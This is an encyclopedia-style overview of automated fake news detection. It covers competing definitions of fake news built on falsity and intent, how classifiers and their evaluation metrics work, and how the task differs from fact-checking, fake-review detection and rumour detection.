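# Fake news detection: predicting whether a news article was written to deceive

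## The task of predicting whether a news article was written to deceive

Fake news detection uses software to predict how likely it is that a news article was written to deceive its readers. The software is nearly always a classifier, a program that learns from articles people have already labelled fake or genuine and then scores new ones. People decide how to use the scores. For example, a website may attach a warning to a high-scoring article, or a fact-checking desk may check it first.

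Intent complicates the definition of fake news. A reporter who trusts a bad source and a propagandist who makes one up can print the same false sentence, but only the propagandist set out to deceive. Scholars also disagree about how broad the term "fake news" should be. Some reserve it for deliberate falsehood presented as news, while others apply it to false or misleading news of any origin.

### From lie detection to news

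Programs for detecting lies in text are older than programs for detecting fake news. They rest on the idea that lying changes how people write. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) traces this idea to several psychological theories. According to one, lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars use simpler sentences. According to another, liars distance themselves from what they are saying, so they write "I" and "me" less often. Researchers measured such cues by counting words and tested them on e-mails, dating profiles, product reviews and exaggerated résumés.

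Hardly anyone had tried them on news. Victoria Rubin, an information scientist at Western University in Ontario, set out to do so with two doctoral students, Niall (Nadia) Conroy and Yimin Chen. *Towards News Verification* (Rubin, Conroy and Chen, 2015) sketched a system that would compare a new report with past truthful and deceptive ones and, if the result crossed a set threshold, alert users to check the facts themselves.

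They acknowledged that the method they were borrowing was shaky. Earlier programs had been about 70 to 74% accurate, usually on restricted topics, and researchers had not agreed on any set of cues that worked across situations, genres and cultures. In *Detecting deception in online information and news*, a FIMS News profile from Western's Faculty of Information and Media Studies, Rubin said that most earlier work belonged to interpersonal psychology, law enforcement and border security, and that news "can be biased, subjective, erroneous, but not necessarily deceptive".

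In November 2015 the group presented three short papers at the annual meeting of the Association for Information Science and Technology, two of which formulate the task. *Deception Detection for News* describes it as predicting the chances that a particular news item is intentionally deceptive, based on truthful and deceptive news seen before. *Automatic Deception Detection* describes it as placing news on a continuum of veracity, with a measure of certainty.

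These two formulations define slightly different tasks. The first outputs the probability that the author meant to deceive. The second outputs a position on a scale of veracity and a degree of confidence in that position. If veracity simply means whether the article is true, neither of these numbers concerns the author. An honest article full of mistakes would score low on veracity and still have a low chance of being deceptive. The second formulation does have one practical advantage. A two-sentence news item gives a program very little to work with, and a middling position marked "low certainty" shows this, whereas a probability of 0.5 could equally mean that there was plenty of evidence on both sides.

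### Why anyone wanted a machine

Part of the case was that people are bad at catching lies. The usual figure for their accuracy is 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest body of evidence for it comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), in which Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, and the midpoint is 54%. Judges also lean towards believing statements. At those rates, they would call only 43% of statements lies if given equal numbers of lies and truths.

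Bond and DePaulo's 54% may not apply to news, because the studies behind it had people judge lies in real time, with no aids and no training. Somebody reading an article knows who published it, may know something about the subject, and can look things up. Rubin and colleagues nevertheless used the figure as the human benchmark for their own program.

People do much better when researchers ask them about news directly. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental papers in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items, most of them headlines. Participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news on average, a large gap by the standards of psychology. They erred in the opposite direction from Bond and DePaulo's judges, doubting true news slightly more than they believed false news.

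There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Asking people to rate accuracy makes them pay attention to it, which they may not do while scrolling. Nearly all the false items came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, so someone had already found them worth debunking. In three of the papers, which instead drew headlines automatically from news outlets and had people rate them soon after publication, Pfänder and Altay found weaker discernment and a tilt towards credulity. The ratings also measure only whether people can tell that news is false, not whether they can tell that its author meant to deceive. Still, human incompetence seems a weaker argument for automating fake news detection than for automating lie detection generally.

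The better argument is that fact-checkers are often too slow and miss many stories. *Towards News Verification* gives the example of an October 2008 post on iReport, a CNN site for unedited contributions from the public, which falsely stated that Steve Jobs had been rushed to hospital with a heart attack. Apple's share price swung that same day, and fact-checkers seldom work that fast. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They searched Google for fact-checks of each story and found any for only 63, or 47%. The median fact-check came out four days after the story first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a story went up before its fact-check.

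That search would have missed fact-checks that Google ranked low, so true coverage may be a little higher. But coverage outside the United States is probably worse, because the United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country and they are busiest during a national election. A program that scores an article in a fraction of a second would help with coverage and delay. It would help less with the third problem Wack and colleagues found, which is that fact-checks made up under 1.2% of the posts in these conversations.

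### How a classifier arrives at a score

The standard method is supervised classification, "supervised" because the program learns from answers that people supply.

The task starts with a corpus, a collection of articles each labelled, say, 1 for fake and 0 for genuine. Researchers set some of the articles aside as a test set and use the rest to train a program. They turn every article into numbers called features, which measure properties such as how often a word occurs or how long the sentences are. (A neural network learns its own features from the raw text during training.) Training means finding a rule that predicts the labels from the features.

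Logistic regression, one of the methods that Rubin and colleagues used, is about the simplest such rule. Each feature x gets a weight w, and the program adds up the weighted features together with a constant b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model uses only two features, the number of exclamation marks in an article and the number of sources it names, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.2. An article with three exclamation marks and one named source gets z = −0.2 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.7, and so a score of about 0.85. An article with no exclamation marks and four named sources gets z = −2.2 and a score of 0.10. To find the weights, the training program compares its scores with the labels, adjusts the weights so that fake articles score slightly higher and genuine ones slightly lower, and repeats this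 until further adjustments stop helping.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the first article and passes the second.

The last step is to test the program on the articles set aside at the start. A program with enough adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its training articles, and then its score on those articles is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. In the Western group's own first trial, on real and invented stories from a radio quiz, logistic regression correctly sorted 70% of the training stories but 56% of the held-out ones, which was not a statistically significant improvement over guessing.

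The meaning of the score also depends on the labels. A score of 0.85 estimates the chance that an article was written to deceive only if a 1 in the corpus means "written to deceive". If a 1 means "published by a site on a blacklist", the same calculation estimates the chance that the article came from such a site, whatever the researchers call the output.

### How researchers measure a detector

Take an invented test set of 1,000 articles, 100 of them fake and 900 genuine. The share of fakes, 10% here, is the base rate. A detector with its threshold at 0.5 produces this table:

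| | Actually fake | Actually genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed as genuine | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all articles that the detector classifies correctly, which here is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A program that never flags anything would score 90%, because it would get all 900 genuine articles right.

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are fake, 80 / 170, or 47%, so more than half of this detector's warnings are about honest articles. Recall is the share of fake articles that the detector flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. The program that never flags anything has a recall of zero, which is why researchers rarely report accuracy alone when one class is much larger than the other. Google's teaching material cautions that precision becomes less meaningful when a test set contains only one or two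 positive cases.

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above, F1 is 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is, so a detector can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one measure. A program that flags all 1,000 articles has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 also leaves out the genuine articles that the detector correctly passes (teaching slides, LMU Munich), so the 810 in the table don't affect it.

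All four figures depend on the threshold. At a higher threshold, the detector might flag only 50 of the fakes and 10 of the genuine articles, raising precision to 83% and lowering recall to 50%. Whether this is better depends on whether a false accusation or a missed fake does more harm. A platform that deletes articles automatically should use the higher threshold, but a newsroom looking for leads can accept the lower one.

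AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of genuine articles wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, counting a tie as half. The invented test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the detector puts 81,000 of them in the right order. Random scores give 0.5. Because AUC compares one fake with one genuine article at a time, it does not depend on the base rate, whereas precision falls when fakes are rarer.

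### Intent and its substitutes

All of these measures depend on the labels being correct, which is a lot to assume when the labels are supposed to record intent to deceive.

Rubin and colleagues define truthful news as news that matches the writer's knowledge. Applying this definition requires knowing what the writer knew, which the article does not contain. A fact-check cannot supply it either, because a writer can honestly say something false or say something true while trying to deceive. In an example from Velutharambath and colleagues, a person who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth writes the opposite to seem well informed, so the sentence is true but the writer is being deceptive.

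People who build corpora label articles using proxies for the intent to deceive. Some use the publisher's reputation, and others use a fact-checker's verdict on the article's claims. Others pay writers to produce fake stories, so the intent is known, but it comes from the assignment. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes a corpus designed around malicious intent, but even there, annotators first judge an article's credibility and look for intent only in articles they consider disinformation.

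Using a substitute label would matter less if deception left detectable traces in the text, because a classifier might then learn them even from imperfect labels. Velutharambath and colleagues tested for such traces by asking participants to write arguments in favour of given statements and report whether they believed them. In two of the three corpora, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, in case arguing had changed their minds. A text counted as deceptive if its writer reported not believing the statement it argued for, whether or not the statement was true. Familiar linguistic cues showed negligible correlations with deception in all three corpora, which included German and English texts. Several kinds of classifiers, including large language models, performed close to chance, although some of the same models had done well on older deception datasets. The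 team attributes those earlier results largely to quirks in how researchers had collected the data.

People who write arguments for a study have little at stake, with no audience to win over and no advertising to sell. People who fabricate news for a living may well write differently from people who report it. But any difference could come from their trade, their haste or their taste in headlines as easily as from lying, and a classifier trained on their articles cannot separate these causes.

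## What counts as fake news: falsity, intent and the form of news

Definitions of fake news use up to three conditions: the content is false, the author means to deceive, and the text takes the form of news. Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues (2018) require all three in *Fake News vs Satire*. Fact-checkers can test the first condition. The second excludes reporters' mistakes, and the third excludes lies told elsewhere, such as in a campaign speech or a phishing e-mail. Tandoc, Lim and Ling (2017) argue in *Defining “Fake News”* that the form matters because a story that looks like journalism gains some of journalism's credibility.

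*A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020) uses the same three properties to distinguish related terms. Disinformation is false and aims to mislead, but it need not be news. False news is any news that is false, whatever its author intended. Cherry-picking misleads with facts that are mostly true.

### The narrow definition

The usual starting point is *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, in which the economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) define fake news as articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". Their example is a made-up story that an FBI agent suspected of leaking Hillary Clinton's e-mails had died in a murder-suicide. It appeared on denverguardian.com, a site that existed to publish such stories under a name resembling a newspaper's.

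They rule out six things:

- unintentional reporting mistakes
- rumours that did not start with a particular article
- conspiracy theories, which are hard to verify and usually start with people who believe them
- satire that readers are unlikely to take as fact
- false statements by politicians
- reports that are slanted or misleading but not outright false

The narrow definition picks out the kind of fake news producer described in the paper's economic model. This producer spends nothing on finding out what happened, so its stories are uncorrelated with the truth, and it seeks quick clicks instead of a reputation. An ordinary biased outlet, by contrast, gathers some information and then tilts it towards what its readers like to hear.

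In their survey of detection methods, *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, Shu, Sliva and colleagues (2017) use a shortened version of the definition, "intentionally and verifiably false". They argue that looking at intent leads to a deeper understanding of the subject, that the definition removes confusion with related concepts, and that any technique for verifying truth that works under the narrow definition also works under a broader one. The last reason is correct, but a program that finds false articles still has to identify which of them are deliberately false.

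"Intentionally false" is also ambiguous, because it can include satire, whose writers know the story is false but don't want anyone to believe it. Allcott and Gentzkow add that the story "could mislead readers", so whether satire counts depends on its likely effect on the audience. Golbeck and colleagues require that the story be designed to deceive, which makes the test the author's purpose. The two definitions therefore classify some satire differently, although both are considered narrow.

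### The broad definition

Zhou and Zafarani give both a broad and a narrow definition of fake news. The broad definition is false news, where "news" includes articles, claims, statements, speeches and posts. They offer it for practical reasons, because an author's intention is hard to establish and the existing corpora, many of which come from fact-checking websites, record whether something is true but very little about why it was written.

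Their narrow definition is "intentionally false news published by a news outlet". They argue that it matches what the public has understood by "fake news" since the 2016 US election, and that deceptive news does more harm than careless news and is harder to recognise, because it is disguised as the truth. But it is unclear what counts as a news outlet. They give CNN and the *New York Times* as examples, which leaves open whether a site like denverguardian.com, a news outlet in name only, would qualify.

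Some researchers let fact-checkers alone decide what counts as fake news. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French thesis, provisionally defines fake news as whatever fact-checkers have called fake news. Under this definition, a false story that nobody has checked isn't fake news. This would exclude more than half of the election stories that Wack and colleagues followed.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their definitions. Allcott and Gentzkow defined fake news by falsity and intent, but they built their database from 156 election stories that fact-checking sites had categorised as false.

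### How intent drops out of the mathematics

Shu and colleagues also state the task formally. An article *a* has a publisher, described by features such as name, web domain and age, and content, meaning the headline, text and images. Each time a user uᵢ spreads the article with a post pᵢ at time t, this adds one engagement, (uᵢ, pᵢ, t), to a set E. The detector is a function from this information to one of two values:

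F : E → {0, 1}

F(a) = 1 if *a* is a piece of fake news, and 0 otherwise

The survey includes E because it covers social media, where a program can use data on who shared an article and when. Many detectors use only the text.

This formula includes the author's intent only through the words "fake news". To learn F, a program needs labelled examples, and Shu and colleagues list four public corpora that could supply them. Two use fact-checkers' ratings of truthfulness as labels, the third uses a list of unreliable websites, and the fourth uses crowd workers' judgements of credibility. None of these labels records the author's intent.

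Zhou and Zafarani's survey has the same gap. They write that style-based methods can assess intention, on the assumption that people who mean to mislead write in a special style. But in their formal statement of the problem, every training article is labeled 0 for "true" or 1 for "fake".

A line of probability shows what goes missing. Write x for everything the program can measure about an article. Then:

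P(false and deceptive | x) = P(false | x) × P(deceptive | false, x)

The left-hand side is the chance that the article meets the narrow definition. A program can learn the first factor on the right from labels of "true" and "false", but these labels contain no information about the second, the chance that a false article with these features is deceptive.

The second factor, the chance that an article is deliberately false if it is false, probably varies between articles, so a detector trained on truth labels can rank them in the wrong order. If this chance were the same for every article, the scores would be too high but the order would be right. Suppose a hurried report on an earthquake has a 60% chance of being false, but only a 10% chance of being deliberately so if it is. Its chance of being a deliberate falsehood is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. A polished story on an obscure site has a 40% chance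 of being false and a 90% chance of being deliberately so if it is, which makes 36%. The detector ranks the earthquake report as more likely to be fake, although the other story is six times as likely to be a deliberate falsehood.

Some corpora label intent, including the one in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, but much machine-learning work doesn't use such labels. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes fake news detection as determining whether a claim is "truthful or fabricated". This description omits honest mistakes, which are neither truthful nor fabricated.

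### Three types of fakes

*Deception Detection for News*, a 2015 paper from the Western group, divides fakes into serious fabrications, hoaxes and satire. Hornoiu (2019) explains in *Some Considerations on Fake News Detection* why the division matters for building a detector.

Serious fabrications include exposed cases of fraudulent reporting, and Hornoiu also counts unverified tabloid stories. Researchers have to collect exposed frauds case by case, which is slow. But the people who write them have something to lose if caught, and may show the same verbal cues as other liars.

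Hoaxes are false stories written to go viral, and established outlets sometimes pick them up by mistake. Hoaxes tend to be one-offs that appear on several platforms, so Hornoiu thinks a detection program should look at how the story spreads as well as the text.

Satire imitates news to amuse or criticise. It can reduce the accuracy of a classifier that sorts articles into real and fake, because the program may treat signs of humour or exaggeration as signs of deception.

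Golbeck and colleagues object that the paper never explains why it uses these categories and not others. The categories also fit badly with the narrow definition. Shu and colleagues say that hoaxes are not fake news if their only motive is fun or scamming particular people. This excludes hoaxes because of their motive, even though a hoaxer who is only having fun still intends to deceive people, at least for a while.

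### Tandoc and colleagues' typology

Tandoc and colleagues read 34 academic articles published between 2003 and 2017 and found six meanings of "fake news." They classified these meanings by facticity, the degree to which an item relies on facts, and by the author's immediate intention to deceive.

| | High intention to deceive | Low intention to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **High facticity** | Native advertising, propaganda, manipulated photos | News satire |
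| **Low facticity** | Fabrication | News parody |

The 34 articles most often use "fake news" to mean satire, which here covers programmes such as *The Daily Show* that joke about real events, while parody, as in *The Onion*, makes the events up. Native advertising is paid material laid out as journalism. A feature on women in prison on the *New York Times* website, for example, promoted the television series *Orange Is the New Black*. It contained statistics and interviews, and only a banner and some small print showed who had paid for it. One manipulated photo, of waves battering the Statue of Liberty during Hurricane Sandy, was made from a real image of the storm and a disaster film.

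The grid shows how scholars have used the phrase "fake news", but Tandoc and colleagues don't endorse every use. They disagree that satire is fake news, and they observe that current definitions focus on the fabrication cell.

They also ask whether an article is still fake news if nobody believes it, and suggest that the audience helps to make it fake. If so, a program that scores an article on publication would have to do so before readers have reacted, and the correct answer could change later even if the article stayed the same.

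### Hard cases

The six cases below all look like news, so they differ only in falsity and intent.

| Case | False? | Meant to deceive? | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting error | Yes | No | Not fake | Fake |
| Satire taken literally | Yes | No | Disputed | Fake |
| True facts selected to mislead | No | Yes | Not fake | Not fake |
| Invented story that turns out true | No | Yes | Not fake | Not fake |
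| Sincere believer repeating a hoax | Yes | Not by the believer | Disputed | Fake |
| Story invented for advertising money | Yes | Yes | Fake | Fake |

Allcott and Gentzkow don't count honest errors as fake news, such as an incorrect story that a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. was gone from the Oval Office after Trump moved in. Psychologists who study lying would agree, because they define deception as a knowing attempt to create a false belief (Rubin, 2017, *Deception Detection and Rumor Debunking for Social Media*), and a mistaken reporter believes the story.

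Satire is harder to classify. In July 2016 the site WTOE 5 News reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and people shared the story more than a million times on Facebook. The "About" page described WTOE 5 News as a fantasy news website, but the article carried no such warning. Allcott and Gentzkow count the story as fake news because readers could take it as fact. A satire disclaimer is also weak evidence that a site doesn't intend to deceive. Golbeck and colleagues found many fake news sites that call themselves satirical at the bottom of the page, as an "out" against accusations, but have nothing satirical in their articles. They dropped all borderline stories from their collection.

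Real satirists want at least some readers to catch on. Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016), who set out to build a program that flags satire, describe it in *Fake News or Truth?* as a type of deception that deliberately includes clues to its own falsity. Some readers miss the clues. After *The Onion* named Kim Jong Un the sexiest man alive, China's *People's Daily* ran a 55-page photo spread on him. Facebook also shows stories from *The Onion* and the *New York Times* in the same layout. Terian (2022), in *What Kind of News*, warns that researchers who concentrate on satire, because it is easy to find and collect, may overlook actual fake news.

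Articles that mislead with true facts fall outside both definitions, although Rubin counts omission, equivocation and concealment as ways to deceive, alongside lying. Allcott and Gentzkow deliberately exclude such articles, classing them as "filtering" rather than "distortion". *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), which presents a detector that models intent, acknowledges that harmful intent can work through truthful content but targets fake news as the more harmful case. This is a sensible way to limit a project, but a detector that worked perfectly under either definition could still miss a good deal of news written to deceive.

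A fabricated story that turns out to be true is a rarer case, but it shows the difference between falsity and intent more clearly. If a site makes up a minister's resignation and the minister happens to resign that evening, a fact-checker who looks the next day will rate the story true, even though the writer tried to pass off an invention as a report. In Allcott and Gentzkow's model, fake news stories are uncorrelated with the truth, so some will be true by chance, and this site would still count as a fake news producer. But their written definition requires falsity, so it excludes the story.

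When someone republishes a false story they sincerely believe, whether it is fake news depends on whose intent counts. Suppose a hoaxer posts a story and a blogger who believes it reprints it word for word. Both copies are fake news if the originator's intent counts, but only the hoaxer's is if each publisher's intent counts. No program that reads only the text can tell the copies apart. Such sharing is common. In a Pew survey that Golbeck and colleagues cite, 23% of US adults said they had shared fake news, and 14% said they had done so knowingly.

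Someone who writes fake news for money may not care what readers believe, but can still intend to deceive them. Teenagers in Veles, a town in Macedonia, earned tens of thousands of dollars from advertising on stories favouring both Trump and Clinton. Tandoc and colleagues separate the immediate intention from the final goal. The teenagers' goal was money, but the stories earned it by making people think they were reading real news. Intent to deceive therefore does not require a political aim, and a detector of partisanship would measure something other than that intent.

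### Yes or no, degrees, and probabilities

Shu and colleagues choose a detector that outputs 0 or 1 because they see fake news as a distortion introduced by the publisher, and researchers on media bias usually model distortion as binary. This reasoning relies on convention, and many fact-checkers use more than two ratings. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates statements on six levels, from "true" to "pants on fire".

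Hornoiu argues for rating truth in degrees, citing a claim by George Osborne, then Britain's Chancellor, that real household disposable income was rising. Income had risen in the latest quarter with available figures, and from 2011 to 2012, but it was lower over the latest four quarters than over the four before. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the claim "half true". A program can learn such ratings by ordinal classification, which uses the order of the classes, so that mistaking "true" for "mostly true" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "false".

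Zhou and Zafarani define a continuous measure of truth for automated fact-checking. A program breaks an article into simple statements, gives each a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true) by comparing it with a store of known facts, and combines the values, for instance by averaging them. With a plain average, an article with nine true background statements and one invented central claim gets a misleadingly high score of 0.9. A weighted average could give the central claim more influence, but someone would have to decide which claim is central.

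A second problem with this score is that Zhou and Zafarani compute each statement's value as a probability but interpret the total as a degree of truth. A total of 0.5 could come from an article in which half the statements are certainly false or from one in which the program gives every statement even odds of being true, and an editor would want to treat those articles differently.

Deception can have degrees too. Rubin describes a seven-point scale from truth to deception. Human judges were right between 50% and 63% of the time, depending on how far along the scale a message had to be to count as deceptive, and more extreme deceptions were easier to spot. The labels for any yes-or-no detector depend on such a cut-off, and moving it can change the accuracy without changing the program.

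A probability of deception measures the program's confidence, not how much of the article is fabricated. An article can have a 0.5 chance of being a complete fabrication and no chance of being a partial one. A probability is the most natural output for predicting intent, and an editor can turn it into a yes or no by choosing a threshold.

### Whether to keep the phrase

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects, says in Penn State's *Researchers identify seven types of fake news, aiding better detection* that several colleagues have abandoned the term "fake news" because they consider it muddy, confusing and "weaponized by certain partisan sources". Data & Society's *Dead Reckoning* (2018) describes how the Trump administration took up the phrase to undermine outlets such as the *New York Times*, CNN and BuzzFeed. A politician who calls an accurate report fake news is not judging it by falsity,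 intent or the form of news.

Zhou and Zafarani reply that researchers can define the term themselves by judging falsity against objective facts, not anyone's preferences. Sundar's own team responded by sorting fake news into seven types, which gives people and programs specific categories to look for. These are good answers to the political misuse, at least within research. They help less when a website labels an article "fake", because its readers will still have the political meaning in mind.

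The criticism that "fake news" is a loose term is harder to answer, because researchers use it loosely themselves. *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (2025) introduces fake news as fabricated content meant to deceive the reader, but a few lines later bases its categories on a definition that applies regardless of motive. Some English-language studies have switched to "misinformation", but definitions of that word also conflict. Zhou and Zafarani use it for false information regardless of intent, while a definition that Tandoc and colleagues cite restricts it to false information that people share inadvertently.

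## How the task differs from fact-checking, fake-review detection and rumour detection

Several related tasks use the same methods as fake news detection, and sometimes the same corpora. The table compares them by what the program receives, the question it should answer, the evidence it can use and the answer it gives.

| Task | Input | Question | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news detection | A news article | Did the author write it to deceive? | The article's wording, sometimes its publisher and who shared it | A probability, or "fake" or "genuine" |
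| Fact-checking | A claim | Do trusted sources bear it out? | Documents and statistics from elsewhere | Supported, refuted or not enough information |
| Fake-review detection | A customer review | Did the reviewer make up the experience? | The review's wording, its star rating, the reviewer's other reviews | "Fake" or "genuine" |
| Rumour detection | A social media post | Had anyone verified the story when the post went up? | The post, replies to it, earlier posts about the event | "Rumour" or "non-rumour" |
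| Stance detection | A text and a claim | Does the text agree with the claim? | The two texts | Agree, disagree, discuss or unrelated |

### Fact-checking

Fact-checking starts from a single claim, and an article may contain dozens. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into three stages: picking out claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict, ideally with a justification that readers can follow.

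One way to pick out claims is to ask whether the public would want to know if they are true. This test would include "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" but not "water is wet". Another way is to ask whether anyone could check the claim with available evidence, which rules out opinions and private experiences such as "I woke up at 7 am today".

*FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a corpus of 185,445 claims for the other two stages. Annotators wrote short claims, each about a single fact, based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims, for instance by negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general. Some altered claims were still true and others were now false. In a separate round, annotators who did not know which sentence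 a claim came from labelled it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their decision.

One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Supporting it takes two Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving that county's rank by population. Another claim is "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the annotators' instructions favoured "not enough info".

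Thorne and colleagues also built a simple program to show how hard the task was. It works in three steps:

1. Find the five Wikipedia pages whose wording is most similar to the claim.
2. Pick the five most similar sentences from those pages.
3. Pass the claim and the sentences to a neural network, which chooses one of the three labels.

The program chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. When it also had to find the right evidence for supported and refuted claims, its accuracy was 31.87%. Finding the evidence was the main difficulty. In a separate test that supplied the correct sentences, the same kind of network chose the right label about 81% of the time. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that later programs raised the accuracy with evidence to about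 70%, before there were language models that search for evidence themselves.

FEVER is easier than checking news in at least two ways. The claims are already written out, so a program doesn't have to extract them from an article. Also, 87% of them need only one Wikipedia page to check. *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a similar Chinese corpus, describes this as a limitation because real misinformation may draw on several articles.

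A verdict in this kind of fact-checking describes how well a claim fits a chosen source. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) points out that programs treat the evidence as factual. However, sources can be wrong. Thorne and colleagues found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. They avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

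Fact-checking does not depend on the author's intent. The people who wrote the false claims in the FEVER dataset were following instructions and were not trying to deceive anyone.

### How a fact-check and a deception score can disagree

Suppose a news site publishes this report about an invented town:

> Break-ins in Millbrook doubled in the year after a hostel for asylum seekers opened. Police recorded eight, up from four the year before.

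Both sentences are true, but the writer has read a police statement that officers charged a lifelong Millbrook resident with six of the eight break-ins, and leaves this out so that readers will blame the hostel. A fact-checking program would look up the opening date and the police figures and mark every claim as supported. Zhou and Zafarani's method, which averages the truth values of an article's statements, would give the article the top score of 1. A program that estimated intent correctly would give it a high probability of being deceptive.

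Suppose a reporter on another paper covers the same story and includes the arrest, but the police press office has mistyped the total as 18, and the reporter trusts that figure. The fact-checking program would mark the claim as refuted, although the reporter almost certainly didn't mean to deceive anyone.

A human fact-checker might do better with the first article by checking the implied claim that people from the hostel committed the burglaries. To do this, a program would have to extract a claim that isn't stated in the text. Even then, refuting the claim wouldn't show that the writer knew about the arrest.

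Many researchers do not separate fake news detection from fact-checking. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) defines fake news detection as "assessing the truthfulness of claims in news". It distinguishes the two tasks mainly by subject matter, since fake news detection usually focuses on news events and fact-checking covers a broader range. It also includes FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, among its fake news corpora. By the survey's definition, an honest report with a wrong total contains fake news, but a misleading report whose claims are all true does not.

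Other papers do distinguish fake news detection from fact-checking, though not always by intent. Guo and colleagues say that fake news detection assesses whole articles, often considers the intentions behind a claim, and includes labels unrelated to truth, such as satire. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (Murayama, 2021) distinguishes the tasks by their input. A fake news detector receives a news item, while a fact-verification program receives a claim and explicit evidence.

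Murayama adds that even studies that define fake news by intent mostly take their labels from fact-checking sites. A detector trained on such labels learns to predict a fact-checker's verdict without looking anything up. Some programs described as fact-checkers work this way too. Thorne and colleagues mention one that classified about 12,800 PolitiFact statements using only their wording and details about the speaker. Guo and colleagues warn that this approach fails on well-presented misinformation, because the wording doesn't reveal that it is false.

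### Fake reviews

Researchers call fake reviews "opinion spam". *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) studied the kind that people write to pass as authentic. To collect 400 examples, the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, one dollar per review. Each person could submit only one review, of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favourable review, written as if by a customer.

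For comparison, the team took 6,977 reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time contributors, which they considered more likely to be spam. From the remaining 2,124 they chose 400, 20 for each hotel, with lengths similar to those of the fake reviews. Nobody confirmed that the reviewers had stayed at the hotels, so the team could only presume the reviews were truthful.

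Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake.

Classifiers did much better:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 73.0% |
| Psycholinguistic features | 76.8% |
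| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words and two-word sequences | 89.6% |
| Single words, two-word sequences and psycholinguistic features | 89.8% |

The psycholinguistic features came from LIWC, a program that counts words in 80 categories, such as positive emotion, money and family. The word sequences in the last three rows are called n-grams, where n is the number of words. Adding the LIWC features to the n-grams made no significant difference. In each round, the team tested the classifier on hotels absent from the training reviews, so it could not succeed by memorising details of a particular hotel.

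The most useful cues seem to depend on what the writers were lying about. Truthful hotel reviews had more concrete words about the place, such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small". Fake ones mentioned things a person could write about without having been there, such as a husband, a vacation or the name of the city. Fake reviewers also wrote "I" more often, although the theory that liars distance themselves from their words predicts the opposite. Ott and colleagues suspect that the writers were stressing their own presence to sound credible. These cues may not carry over to news, because a person inventing a political scandal isn't describing a hotel and may have no reason to write "I".

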